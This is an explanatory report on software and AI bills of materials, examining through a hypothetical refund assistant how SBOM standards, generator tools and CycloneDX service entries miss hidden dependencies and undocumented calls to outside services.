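# Hidden dependencies and undocumented service calls in deployed AI systems

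## What the inventories of an AI system record

A deployed AI system usually includes ordinary software around the model, such as a web server, libraries that parse text, and code that turns the model's output into actions. It also makes network calls to services that other companies or departments run. People who buy, secure or regulate such a system have to judge it, but they seldom read all of its code. They rely on documents that describe it, and these can be incomplete. The documents may omit a library that ships with the system, a service that receives customer data, or an action the system has the power to take.

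Security engineers have spent years tracking down libraries missing from inventories. Language models add another difficulty because a model can choose which tool to call based on text it reads while running. This is an example of late binding, in which components, services or addresses are chosen when the system runs rather than when it is built. An inventory made at build time cannot record these later choices.

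A hypothetical refund assistant ships as a package of 50 components, each a piece of software or a model file. According to its documentation, the assistant uses three services (an order database, a payment service and an e-mail service) and may make refunds of up to £100 without human approval. A reviewer starts with only these facts.

### Four kinds of record

The software bill of materials (SBOM) is the record that most resembles an inventory. It is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on each other. An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) extends the list to models, datasets and other parts specific to AI systems. The company that makes the software usually generates the SBOM with a tool, though a customer can also generate one from the finished program. The tool works from source code, the build process or compiled files, and should be rerun for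 every new version. People use an SBOM to check what a package contains, and they tend to need it urgently, on the day someone announces a flaw in a popular library and customers want to know whether they have it.

The developer of a tool or service writes its interface description. For a conventional service, this is a reference page or formal specification that programmers read. For a tool that a language model will use, it is a tool description, which consists of the name, input format and explanatory text that the model receives. The developer writes it while writing the tool, based on what they know about the code or intend it to do, and can later edit either one without changing the other. The description is written for callers rather than reviewers, so it covers what a caller can request and in what form.

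Capability documentation includes system cards and manuals. A capability here is an action the system can take, such as running a shell command or sending data over a network, not a measure of the model's skill. Developers publish a system card alongside a model or product to describe what it can do, how it behaved in tests and what its limits are. Their own staff write such documents around the time of release, using design papers and internal test results, to tell users what the system does and may do. The documents may not have been checked by anyone outside the company. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a cryptographically signed AI BOM, objects that model cards, which are similar documents for a single model, are self-reported and enforce no check on the datasets or training code they describe. A company that builds a product on someone else's model also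 inherits a card written before the product existed, which cannot cover the tools the company later attached.

The certification file contains the evidence a producer gives an assessor and the assessor's conclusion about whether the system met a named standard. It is based on tests and documents, some of which the law may prescribe, as the EU's AI Act does. It covers only one version of the system, as it was at the time of the assessment.

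The four records have different authors, sources and dates, so they can contradict each other even if nobody lied. Agreement among them is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if all four were based on one engineer's notes, they will share any omission in those notes.

### The SBOM from 2021 to 2026

The SBOM has the most settled form of these records. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, began to formalise it in 2018. An executive order on cybersecurity then required the department to define an SBOM's minimum contents, which NTIA did on 12 July 2021 in *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021). Chemical Facility Security News (2025) lists the document's three parts as data fields, automation support, and practices and processes. The minimum covered only top-level dependencies, the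 components that a developer includes directly, and not the components that those include in turn.

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaces the NTIA document. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, circulated a revised draft in August 2025 and published the final text with US and foreign partner agencies on 29 July 2026. The final text has 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself (who made it, with which tool, when) and eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash value and hash algorithm. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, so anyone with the file can check whether it is the one listed.

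The old limit on depth is gone, and an SBOM should now cover all components of the target software, including indirect ones. CISA's reason is that when a new vulnerability is reported in a component the SBOM does not list, the recipient should be able to conclude that the vulnerability does not affect them. Under the 2021 rules, a missing entry might only have meant that nobody had looked further down the dependencies.

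An author who leaves out a piece of information must now also state whether it is unknown or withheld, a distinction the 2021 text did not make. A new field, the generation context, records the stage at which the tool collected its data. CISA's examples are "before build", "build" and "after build". Authors may use more specific labels, but none of the examples covers a running system. According to Safronov and colleagues, the two widely used data formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have a similar bias, because both capture static dependencies and offer no validation at run time.

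An SBOM is also allowed to omit files that are not code, though it can include those relevant to security, such as configuration files. This exemption is reasonable for a conventional program. In an AI system, however, a configuration file may contain the address of an outside service, and a text file may contain the instruction to use it. An SBOM can omit both files and still meet the coverage rule.

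CISA acknowledges that the revision leaves questions about cloud software unsettled. It notes that a service's producer and operator share responsibility for securing it, and that the software changes so often that a new SBOM for each change might overwhelm both. It suggests delivering snapshots through an API and leaves any extra fields to later work. The revision's rule on frequency, a new SBOM for each version or update, works well enough for packages. It is less useful to a service's customers because the operator can change the service while the calling system, which has not been rebuilt, keeps its old SBOM.

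The revision adds no elements for AI. CISA acknowledges that AI systems may have components that the minimum elements do not capture, mentions model cards and data cards as possible sources of information, and refers readers to the G7 guidance.

The lack of verification is the gap with the widest consequences. A digital signature, one of the new fields, shows that the SBOM a customer received is the one its author made, but not that its contents are correct. CISA places checks on accuracy, coverage and completeness outside the document's scope, and suggests that organisations use open-source repositories or binary analysis tools to detect components that the SBOM does not list. Yet CISA also says in the appendix that data quality has improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate. That seems overconfident, because SBOM generators make errors and the standard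 offers no way to check accuracy. A component's absence from an SBOM is therefore only as reliable a sign of its absence from the software as the tool that made the list, and a reader usually cannot tell how reliable that tool was.

### The G7 elements for AI

CISA defers to guidance that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published on 12 May 2026. The group brings together the cyber agencies of the G7 countries, in collaboration with the European Commission. Its "SBOM for AI", which this report calls an AI BOM, adds seven clusters of elements to those of a general SBOM.

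| Cluster | Elements | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill of materials itself: author, version, format, tool, date, signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The system as a whole: components, producer, version, data flow, data usage, inputs and outputs, intended application area |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, producer, hash, architecture, training, licence and known limits |
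| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, content, origin, statistics, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software that the system needs in order to run, and a link to a hardware bill of materials where one exists |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, the producer's security policy file, links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics such as robustness, and operating figures such as uptime and latency |

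Nearly half of the elements describe models and datasets. That fits the exercise's original concern, which was where a model came from and what went into it. The elements cover less of what a system does once it is running.

External services appear under the system data flow element. This element calls for a link, reference or description of how data moves between the parts of the system, and the programming interfaces of external services are one of its five examples. But the group describes its examples as illustrative, so an author could arguably fill in the element with a paragraph on data flow that names no external service. Similarly, "tools used by the AI system" is the last example under infrastructure software, but there is no field for what each tool can do.

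No element of the scheme clearly covers the refund assistant's £100 limit. Somebody could list the limit under security controls, whose examples include access controls, but no element records what the system may do without a person's approval. The group considered an element for a system's level of decision making or autonomy, and accepted that it would help in judging how much damage a compromised system could do. It decided against a separate element, noting that different jurisdictions may deal with the matter in other ways, including through safety requirements.

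The group also states that its minimum elements are not mandatory and create no requirements or standards. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's SBOM work from August 2021 to July 2025, has criticised the result on two grounds. He liked much of it, but told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, that much of what the clusters ask for is "hard to measure or even hard to define" precisely enough for different organisations to mean the same thing by it. To CyberScoop, in *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, he said that the document lists types of data that could be useful and that "these aren't the minimum elements". A policy memo that he wrote with a colleague at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, sets out the case at more length. There Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*,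 argue that a list which calls itself optional can hardly serve as a floor, and that entries such as "security controls" or "model input-output properties" are open-ended at best. (They count 48 elements. The group's own lists add up to 50.)

The complaint about the word "mandatory" seems weaker than the one about loose definitions. CISA's 2026 elements also create no new requirements, yet CISA presents them as a baseline, which a buyer can write into a contract. Loose definitions are harder to fix by contract. Two companies can each fill in "security controls" honestly and produce entries that no program could compare, whereas a program can check whether two hashes of the same file, made with the same algorithm, match.

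Dmitry Raidman of the security firm Cybeats, who has built an AI BOM generator, takes a more favorable view. He told CyberScoop that the guidance supplies a clear baseline where none existed and covers 80 to 90% of what people need, but does not deal adequately with run time. That estimate may be fair for most purposes, but much of the problem with hidden dependencies and undocumented calls is in the remaining 10 to 20%.

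### MCP and agent skills

Two recent ways of extending an AI system make run time more important still, and the G7 document names neither.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard through which language models discover and call outside tools. A program called an MCP server offers the tools. The application that hosts the model connects to the server, requests a tool description for each tool, and passes the descriptions to the model as text. To use a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and inputs in the required format. The application forwards the request, the server runs its own code, and the result goes back to the model as text. The model doesn't need to see that code. An SBOM can list the server like any other software if it runs on the same machine as the application, but the code of a server on another company's computers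 isn't part of the package. Because the list of tools arrives over the connection, the operator of a remote server can add or change a tool without anyone rebuilding the system that uses it.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in several steps. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads and follows. The main file has a name, a short description and then the instructions in ordinary prose. The agent typically starts with only the names and descriptions of its skills. When a task appears to match one, it reads the full text, and it may then open other files in the folder or run the scripts. A skill for expense claims might consist of two pages on the company's rules and a small program that reads receipts. An SBOM generator has a fair chance of detecting the program. But the written instructions can also cause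 a network call, for example by telling the agent to post each claim to a web address, and such a sentence doesn't look like a software dependency.

Friedman and Leiserson propose that an AI BOM include or come with a full SBOM of the system, including agent infrastructure and the layers that connect tools. This would cover the software that uses MCP, but would not by itself cover the remote servers it connects to or the instructions in the agent's skills.

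### Listed, declared, granted, reachable, observed

The question "Does the system use the payment service?" combines at least five questions, and evidence for one answer is often poor evidence for the next. The payment service in the refund assistant's documents illustrates how these questions differ.

| Status | What it would mean for the payment service | Where a reviewer would look |
|---|---|---|
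| Listed | The bill of materials has an entry for it | SBOM or AI BOM |
| Declared | A document names it as something the assistant uses | Interface descriptions, capability documentation, certification file |
| Granted | Someone has given the assistant a credential that the service accepts | Access settings, keys, account roles |
| Reachable in the code | Some path through the assistant's code ends in a call to it | Analysis of the code |
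| Observed in operation | The assistant called it, and a log shows the call | Network and application logs |

Only the second row is an established fact about the refund assistant. The four kinds of record cover only the first two rows. For the other three, a reviewer has to examine the system itself, or the accounts and machines it runs on.

A hidden dependency is a component or service that the system relies on, as shown by its code or operation, but that its inventory does not list. A service invocation is a call the system makes, while running, to software operated outside its package. It is an undocumented service invocation if no interface, capability or certification document mentions it. Such a call lacks the status "declared", although a path in the code can show that it is possible and a log can show that it happened.

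Hidden dependencies and undocumented service calls overlap, but either can occur without the other. If the refund assistant's bill of materials covers only the package, the payment service is a hidden dependency because the assistant needs it and the inventory omits it, even though calls to it are well documented. An unlisted library inside a package is also a hidden dependency, and it may involve no outside call at all. Conversely, an AI BOM might list an analytics service in its account of data flow while the manual, the interface descriptions and the certification file all omit it. Every call to that service is then undocumented, even though the service is in the inventory.

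The middle row needs two more terms. A permission is a right granted directly to a program, such as the right to read a folder. Authority is everything the program can bring about, directly or through other programs that act for it. A system's declared authority is what its documents say it may do, to what, and with whose approval. For the refund assistant, this includes issuing refunds of up to £100 without human approval. Whether its access to the payment service also stops at £100 depends on what somebody granted when setting up the account, which cannot be determined from the manual or the bill of materials.

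## Components that the bill of materials leaves out

The refund assistant's package contains 50 components, and its SBOM has 44 entries. Forty of those entries match components in the package, four describe something the package doesn't contain, and ten components are missing from the list. A generator can produce a list like this without malfunctioning, because most generators work from files in which developers declare what a project needs and seldom examine the code itself.

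### From manifest to SBOM

In a Python project, for example, the developer writes a manifest, a text file that names the libraries the project uses directly. For each library, it may give an exact version, a range of versions or no version. A package manager, the program that installs libraries, reads the manifest, downloads each library, reads that library's own manifest, and repeats the process until it has every library the project needs. If the manifest doesn't specify an exact version, the package manager chooses one during installation. Some package managers then write a lock file, which records the exact version of every library, including the indirect ones.

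The generator can then do its work in five steps:

1. It searches the project folder for manifests and lock files whose names it recognises.
2. It parses each file and extracts the names and versions of libraries.
3. If there is no lock file, it either works out the missing versions and indirect dependencies, guesses them, or leaves them out.
4. It may look up details such as the supplier and licence in an online registry.
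5. It writes an entry for each library in a standard format, and records which library depends on which.

*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the SBOM of deepface, a face recognition project. One entry lists facenet-pytorch, version 2.5.3, with an MIT licence and the identifier `pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3`. The identifier combines the registry (PyPI, the main public store of Python packages), the name and the version, so a program can look up the component in a database of known vulnerabilities.

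Early tools differed most at step 3. Cofano, Benedetti and Dell'Amico (2024), in *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem*, built 12 small projects that had the same six dependencies but used different packaging tools, and ran four generators on each. Two of them, Syft and Trivy, only parsed files and dropped any dependency without a version. When the manifest gave a range, Syft turned it into an exact version, so that "2.0 or later" became "2.0". A third, cdxgen, installed the project in a temporary environment and listed the installed packages. The fourth, ORT, queried PyPI. Installing or querying is closer to what happens on a customer's machine, but the resulting list can still be wrong if a newer version of a dependency is released before the customer installs the software.

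Apart from a fallback in cdxgen, none of the four looked at the projects' source code.

### Code that manifests do not record

An SBOM can omit source code that developers copied into a project. A developer who needs one function from an open-source project may paste the file into their own folder. An AI team might do this with research code that was published as loose scripts rather than as an installable package. Because the package manager did not install the copy, no manifest or lock file mentions it, and an SBOM generator that relies on those files will miss it. If someone later announces a flaw in the original project, a person reading the SBOM will see no reason to check for the copy.

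An SBOM can also omit compiled libraries bundled inside Python packages. Packages for numerical work and machine learning often contain compiled code written in other languages. The package manager installs each package as one item, and the SBOM gives it one entry, even though a library inside may have its own maintainers, version numbers and vulnerabilities. A warning about that library will use the library's name, which matches no entry in the SBOM.

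Manifests list optional dependencies in a separate group because they support features that not every user wants. An AI library might put its support for graphics processors in such a group. Cofano and colleagues found that the lock file of Pipenv, a package manager, had a "default" group and a "develop" group, and that Syft and Trivy read only the first. That fault is easy to fix, but the right output isn't obvious. A generator that lists every optional dependency will include some that nobody installed, and one that omits them all will miss some that the operator did install. The project's files don't show which optional dependencies a given customer has installed.

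A program can also load a module whose name it works out while running, perhaps from a configuration file that says which model to use. Because of this late binding, even a generator that reads source code will find a variable where it needs a name. Ordinary imports can cause problems too, because Python code can import any installed library, whether or not a manifest declares it, and the name in the code may differ from the package name. For example, a program that uses the computer vision package opencv-python imports it as "cv2". *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that intercepts dynamic imports and model loading while a job runs.

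Developers often deliver AI systems as container images, which are built in layers. The lowest layers usually come from a base image that someone else made, with an operating system and perhaps the software that drives a graphics processor. The developer's folder refers to the base image only by name, so a generator that scans the folder can miss everything inside the base image. Syft and Trivy can also scan the finished image. That scan should detect software installed by the image's package manager, but it can still fail to identify a file that somebody copied into a layer by hand.

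Radanliev and colleagues report a related omission in AI work, where they rebuilt the software for data analysis jobs in four isolated research environments. The rebuilt versions matched the originals with 98.7% fidelity. They attribute the differences to operating-system libraries that the jobs retrieved dynamically and that were missing from the original SBOM trace. The team was testing its own tool, partly in simulation, so the percentage is weak evidence about other systems, but the missing libraries are a real instance of the problem.

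The omission most specific to AI is the code that a model file can contain. Some formats store little besides numbers, but Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to save models, stores instructions for rebuilding objects in memory. Those instructions can call functions, so loading the file can run code that its author chose. An AI BOM may list the file and its hash, but a matching hash doesn't show whether the file contains code.

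Some models also come with separate Python files that define an unusual design, and the program that loads the model can download and run them if the developer allows it. This code didn't ship in the package, so it isn't a component in the sense used here, but the system still depends on it, and the download is a service invocation. If the developer didn't specify a fixed version, the system may later run different code from what was tested.

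### How accurate the generators are

In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) used four tools (GitHub's own, Microsoft's, Syft and Trivy) to generate software bills of materials (SBOMs) for 10,000 popular GitHub repositories, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages. To check whether the SBOMs were correct, they compiled lists of what 200 repositories in each of three languages really used.

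For Python, the researchers installed each project in a fresh environment and recorded every package installed. For Java, they used the package manager Maven to get the full dependency tree. For JavaScript, they read the project's lock file. They then compared the names in each software bill of materials (SBOM) with these lists.

| Language | Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | Version accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
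| Python | GitHub | 33.7% | 57.3% | 29.0% | 21.6% |
| Python | Microsoft | 44.4% | 66.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |
| Python | Trivy | 20.3% | 32.3% | 19.8% | 27.4% |
| Python | Syft | 13.2% | 34.1% | 13.2% | 31.0% |
| Java | GitHub | 46.8% | 38.2% | 35.9% | 53.7% |
| Java | Microsoft | 79.3% | 98.4% | 84.6% | 95.6% |
| Java | Trivy | 55.7% | 54.9% | 50.5% | 81.9% |
| Java | Syft | 55.7% | 36.9% | 38.7% | 73.5% |
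| JavaScript | GitHub | 88.2% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 90.4% |
| JavaScript | Microsoft | 87.9% | 80.3% | 81.1% | 88.8% |
| JavaScript | Trivy | 65.1% | 26.5% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| JavaScript | Syft | 63.8% | 40.0% | 41.2% | 69.2% |

Precision is the share of an SBOM's components that are also in the reference list. Recall is the share of the reference list that the SBOM includes. F1 combines the two for each repository as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Version accuracy covers only the components that the tool found by name, and is the share of those with exactly the right version. (A fifth measure does the same for licences.)

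Every figure is an average over repositories, so a project with five dependencies counts as much as one with a thousand. This is why F1 can't be calculated from the average precision and recall listed beside it. GitHub's averages for Python would give an F1 of about 42%, but the table lists 29.0%. That can happen if the tool has high precision on some projects and high recall on others, but seldom both on the same one.

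GitHub's tool listed more components per Python project than Microsoft's, but Microsoft's had higher precision and recall, so a longer list was not always more accurate. Accuracy also varied greatly by language. Microsoft's tool found nearly all the packages in Java projects but about two thirds of those in Python projects. The JavaScript results probably overstate the tools' accuracy, because the researchers excluded projects without a lock file and then used the lock file as the correct answer. A tool that parses that file correctly would get close to a perfect score.

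A more important limitation here is that all three reference lists come from package managers or their files. If a Python package contains an unlisted compiled library, the library is missing from both the SBOM and the reference list, so recall doesn't change. The same is true of copied-in source code and code inside a model file. A recall of 98.4% means the tool found 98.4% of what Maven reported, which may be less than what shipped.

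Wang and colleagues first tested whether tools that generate software bills of materials (SBOMs) agree with one another. They ran six generators on 3,287 repositories in C/C++, Java and Python, and compared the tools in pairs. For each pair, they divided the number of matching packages by the length of the longer list. The average was 7.84% for C/C++, 12.77% for Java and 10.09% for Python. Some of the disagreement arises because one tool may list only direct dependencies while another also lists indirect ones. A customer who receives a single SBOM usually can't tell whether it was meant to include indirect dependencies.

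They also checked accuracy on 100 Python repositories, with a reference list that two of the researchers had each verified. The results differ a good deal from those in the table. Microsoft's tool had a precision of 14.5% and a recall of 24.4%. Syft had 17.7% and 12.4%. The best scores, 73.8% and 58.5%, belonged to gh-sbom, a GitHub tool, but they cover only 36 of the 100 repositories. (The tool produces an empty file for a repository whose owner has turned off GitHub's dependency tracking.)

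Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted as correct. Bhuiyan and colleagues counted everything an installation brings in. Wang's team counted the packages found in a project's own files and import statements, which came to 660, fewer than seven per repository. An SBOM that correctly lists a long chain of indirect dependencies could score well on Bhuiyan's measure and badly on Wang's. Wang's measure also includes libraries that the code imports but no manifest declares, which lowers recall for any tool that only reads manifests.

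The version scores are even less comparable. About three quarters of the 660 packages had no stated version, and for these Wang's team marked a tool correct only if it left the version blank. The other team always marks a blank wrong. Microsoft's tool scored 11.1% under the first rule and 69.8% under the second, and both scores could be fair. A claim that a generator is "90% accurate" is therefore hard to interpret unless its maker explains what the reference list contained.

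### A full form and an incomplete list

The refund assistant's SBOM would compare well with most of these results, with a precision of 91% (40/44), a recall of 80% (40/50) and an F1 of 85%.

Suppose the buyer runs a program that checks whether every entry has a name, a version, a supplier, an identifier and any other fields the buyer's standard requires. All 44 entries could pass, because the four false entries can have every field filled as easily as the 40 true ones. The program also can't detect the ten missing components, because it divides filled fields by the 44 entries in the SBOM rather than by the 50 components actually in the system.

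Omitted components matter when someone announces a flaw in a library, because under CISA's 2026 rules a customer should be able to treat an unlisted component as absent. If the flaw is in one of the assistant's 50 components, and each is equally likely, there is a one in five chance that the customer will wrongly conclude that the assistant is safe. The four false entries do less harm, though they might waste an afternoon of somebody's time.

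Wang and colleagues call the result of such checks an "illusion of completeness". All six of their generators filled 100% of the fields that the SPDX and CycloneDX formats make mandatory, but one of them, scancode, didn't find a single correct package in the 100 Python repositories. Half of its SBOMs listed only the repository itself, and the other half contained only information about scancode. The mandatory fields mostly describe the document, so a generator can fill them without listing any dependencies.

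Leaving components out of an SBOM can improve its score. In the SBOMs from GitHub's tool, every listed indirect dependency had a version, in all ten languages. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that when a direct dependency has no version, the tool omits everything beneath it. The tool therefore leaves out the indirect dependencies most likely to lack a version, and the rest score 100%. None of the 10,000 SBOMs met the 2021 US minimum requirements, because the tool never fills in the supplier, so a strict field check would have rejected them all for a reason unrelated to the missing components.

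### Unused code and wrong versions

Code that ships but never runs is a hard case, because a hidden dependency has to be something the system relies on. Suppose one of the ten missing components is a library for reading spreadsheets, left over from an abandoned feature. The SBOM is incomplete without the library, and its omission lowers recall. But if no code path reaches the library, the assistant doesn't rely on it, so it isn't a hidden dependency.

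An SBOM should cover everything in the package, including a library the system doesn't use, because an attacker who gets into the system could use the library and a later update could start calling it. Those risks don't make the library something the system depends on today. It seems best to treat "missing from the SBOM" and "hidden dependency" as separate findings, because a reviewer can establish the first by looking at the package alone, while the second also requires evidence of use. A reviewer who has not yet looked for that evidence should report the first and leave the second open.

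A bill of materials can also list components that the program doesn't use. In the projects that Cofano and colleagues built, the code imported only one of the six dependencies, numpy, but this made no difference to the SBOMs. An entry produced from a manifest shows that somebody declared the library, not that the program uses it.

Both accuracy studies count a component listed under the wrong version as found, not hidden, because they match names first and score versions separately. For someone checking for vulnerabilities, though, a wrong version can be worse than a missing entry, because the search returns results that look definite but apply to different software. Leaving out the version also makes the search less useful. When Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up version 77.0.3 of the Python package setuptools in a vulnerability database, they got two results. Without the version, they got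 six and couldn't tell which ones applied.

When a component is listed with the wrong version, the practical approach is to count the component as listed and the version as an error, and to report figures for both. Counting a wrong version as no match would lower both precision and recall. If one of the refund assistant's 40 matches had the wrong version, precision would fall to 39/44 (89%) and recall to 39/50 (78%). The effect can be much larger on real projects. Microsoft's tool found 66.4% of Python packages and had the right version for 69.8% of those it found. Multiplying these percentages suggests that fewer than half of the installed packages appeared with both the right name and the right version. This is a rough estimate because both percentages are averages over repositories.

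### What better tools could fix

Some of these omissions may be temporary, because SBOM generators are fairly young and many of their faults are ordinary bugs that can be fixed. Cofano and colleagues traced seven kinds of error to the generators, such as ignoring a standard type of manifest or reading only half of a lock file. The 98.4% recall for Java also suggests that a generator can find almost every declared dependency when the package manager provides complete and consistent information.

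*The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (Benedetti, Cofano and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator built into pip, Python's standard package manager, so that the code that decides what to install also writes the software bill of materials (SBOM). The paper reported average precision and recall 60% higher than those of the best existing tools, and a tenth of the false positives. These are the developers' own results, but the approach makes sense because a second program no longer has to imitate pip.

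Wang and colleagues compared six tools in October 2024 and repeated the comparison in October 2025 with the newest versions. Average agreement on packages fell from 7.84% to 6.77% for C/C++, from 12.77% to 8.70% for Java, and from 10.09% to 8.42% for Python. They conclude that the gap is not closing by itself. On average, the old and new versions of the same tool agreed on only about half of the packages.

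This is good evidence against waiting for the tools to converge, but it doesn't quite show that none of them improved. Average agreement would remain low even if one tool became excellent while the other five stayed poor, and a customer needs only one good generator.

Some components would be missing from the bill of materials even if the generator read every manifest and lock file perfectly.

| Missing component | Would a perfect reader of manifests and lock files list it? | What could reveal it |
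|---|---|---|
| Copied-in source code | No | Comparing the code with known open-source projects |
| Compiled library inside a package | No, only the outer package | Analysing the compiled files, or a list from the package's maker |
| Optional dependency | Yes, but without knowing whether anyone installed it | Inspecting the installed system |
| Dynamically loaded module | Only if the developer declared it | Configuration files, or a record of the program running |
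| Software in a base image | Not from the project folder | Scanning the finished image |
| Code in or fetched with a model file | No | Inspecting the model file and the code that loads it |

Better parsing would help with optional dependencies and with any dynamically loaded module that a developer has declared. Catching the components in the other rows would take a tool that examines something else, or a developer who writes down more. Some version errors also start with developers. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined 9,575 Python entries without a version in GitHub's SBOMs and found that 62% came from a manifest in which the developer hadn't specified one. A generator can fill in the current version for these entries, but it can't recover the developer's choice because the developer didn't make one.

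The optimists are probably right about declared packages, at least in languages with a strong package manager, but they have much less reason for confidence about other components. Neither of the 2026 studies measured how much software reaches users as copied files, bundled libraries or code inside models, and a tool could find everything on either team's reference list and still miss most of this software. AI systems seem especially exposed because they often combine Python, compiled numerical code, large base images and model files from elsewhere, but neither study counted how many of their components are missed for that reason.

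## Calls to outside services that no component list shows

A corrected SBOM that listed exactly the refund assistant's 50 components would still omit the order database, the payment service and the e-mail service, because their code runs elsewhere and doesn't ship in the package. It would also omit two services that none of the assistant's documents mention. One is a usage-analytics endpoint, an address that a developer wrote into the code and that accepts reports on how people use the assistant. The other is a translation service, which a library in the package calls at an address it reads from a configuration file.

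The CycloneDX format lists components and services separately. It describes components as first-party and third-party parts, including models and source code, and services as external APIs "that the software may call". Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard*, which defines the format, makes both lists optional. A bill of materials can therefore be valid, and complete as a list of components, without listing any services.

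Anyone who has a software package can open it and compute a hash of each component. The caller of a remote service has an address and whatever the provider discloses, but never receives the service's code and so cannot hash it. A CycloneDX service entry also has no field for a hash.

### A network library and an address

To call a service, a program needs the service's address and code that can send a request over a network. The code usually comes from a general-purpose library, which has the same single entry in the SBOM whether the program contacts one service or fifty. The address is text that no package manager installs, so an SBOM generator that reads manifests would not normally record it.

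A developer can write the service's address into the source code, as with the analytics endpoint. The program can also read the address from configuration, as with the translation service, which lets whoever installs the program change it. Or the program can get the address from a tool registry, a directory of the tools currently available and where to reach them. Finally, a language model can supply the address. For example, an agent with a general tool for fetching web pages might read an address in a customer's e-mail and request that page. Somebody could have listed the tool beforehand, but not the address.

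### Four kinds of call

A hosted model is probably the most familiar case. The package contains a small client library that sends the prompt to the company that runs the model. The component list shows only this library, even though the model may do most of the system's work. Client libraries often let the developer set the address where requests go, and many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so changing one line can send every prompt to a different company without changing the component list.

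Usage reporting differs because the system can usually work without it. If the analytics endpoint disappeared, the refund assistant could presumably still issue refunds, so it is hard to describe the endpoint as a hidden dependency. Each request to it is still an undocumented service call, and a customer who cares where data goes will want to know about it.

The translation service belongs to a third group, in which a library makes the call. A developer might add the library to translate text without noticing that it sends the text to an outside service. The developer's own code would then contain neither the service's address nor a network request. If the assistant needs the translations to deal with some customers, the undocumented service is also a hidden dependency.

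The last group is tools that a system discovers while running, such as those an MCP server offers. The model may choose a tool that didn't exist when the developers wrote the documentation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and put this network of outside tool servers in a separate layer from the execution of tools. One reason to treat them separately is that a model cannot tell a malicious MCP server from a legitimate one by how it presents itself.

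### What a service entry can record

CycloneDX can describe a service in fair detail. Ecma's general assembly adopted the current version, 1.7, in December 2025 as *Standard ECMA-424* (Ecma International, 2025). The entry below describes the refund assistant's analytics endpoint. The provider, address and data label are placeholders, and a real entry would give the full address.

```json
{
  "services": [
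    {
      "bom-ref": "usage-analytics",
      "provider": { "name": "Example Analytics Ltd" },
      "name": "Usage analytics",
      "endpoints": ["analytics.example/v1/events"],
      "authenticated": true,
      "x-trust-boundary": true,
      "data": [
        { "classification": "usage data", "flow": "inbound" }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The first field, `bom-ref`, is a label that other parts of the file can use to refer to the service. Different people have the knowledge needed to fill in the other values.

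| Field | What it records | Who would have to know it |
|---|---|---|
| `provider` and `name` | The organisation that provides the service, and what the service is called | Whoever opened the account |
| `endpoints` | The address or addresses of the service | The developer for analytics; whoever edits the configuration for translation |
| `authenticated` | Whether the service requires callers to prove who they are | The developer who wrote the call, or the provider |
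| `x-trust-boundary` | Whether using the service crosses from one zone of trust into another | Security staff at the organisation that runs the assistant |
| `classification` | The type and sensitivity of the data | Whoever is responsible for the customer data |
| `flow` | The direction in which the data moves | The developer who wrote the call |

The direction of a data flow is easy to record incorrectly. HexDocs' *API reference* for a library that handles CycloneDX files lists four permitted values (inbound, outbound, bi-directional and unknown), defined relative to the service. Usage data sent from the assistant to the analytics service is therefore "inbound". An author thinking about the assistant would naturally write "outbound", and a customer's program that searched for data leaving the organisation would then return the wrong result.

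The developer and the customer can draw the trust boundary in different places. If the assistant's maker ran the analytics endpoint itself, its developers might see no boundary between the assistant and the endpoint. For a customer who installs the assistant on its own machines, the same call sends data to another company. The developer can't judge for every customer whether the call crosses a boundary, and customers can't judge for themselves unless they know the call exists.

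The only field CycloneDX requires for a service is its name. An entry containing only the name "Usage analytics" is valid, even though it omits where the data goes. Optional fields include the service's version and the name of its trust zone, but there is no field for the actions a caller may request. An entry for the payment service could record that payment data flows in both directions without recording that the caller may request refunds.

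The format can also show which part of the system makes a call. CycloneDX's *Service Dependencies* distinguishes direct dependencies, in which a component or service explicitly relies on another service, from transitive ones, in which that service relies on further services. An author uses the labels to connect the components and services. If the refund assistant's list linked the translation library to the translation service, a reviewer could see which component to remove if the customer didn't want the service.

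CycloneDX has an optional `compositions` section where authors can state how complete their lists are. Without it, a missing list of services could mean that the software calls none or that nobody checked for any.

Scanning tools can find some of these services. The security firm ReversingLabs reports that its scanner found 31 services in one disk image, most of them Amazon's, with others from Google, GitHub, Azure and Slack. This is a vendor's account of its own product on a single example, and it doesn't show how many services the scanner missed, but it suggests that a list written from memory would be incomplete. Such a scanner would have a good chance of finding the refund assistant's analytics endpoint, because the address is in the code. It might not find the translation service if the customer supplies the configuration file after installation.

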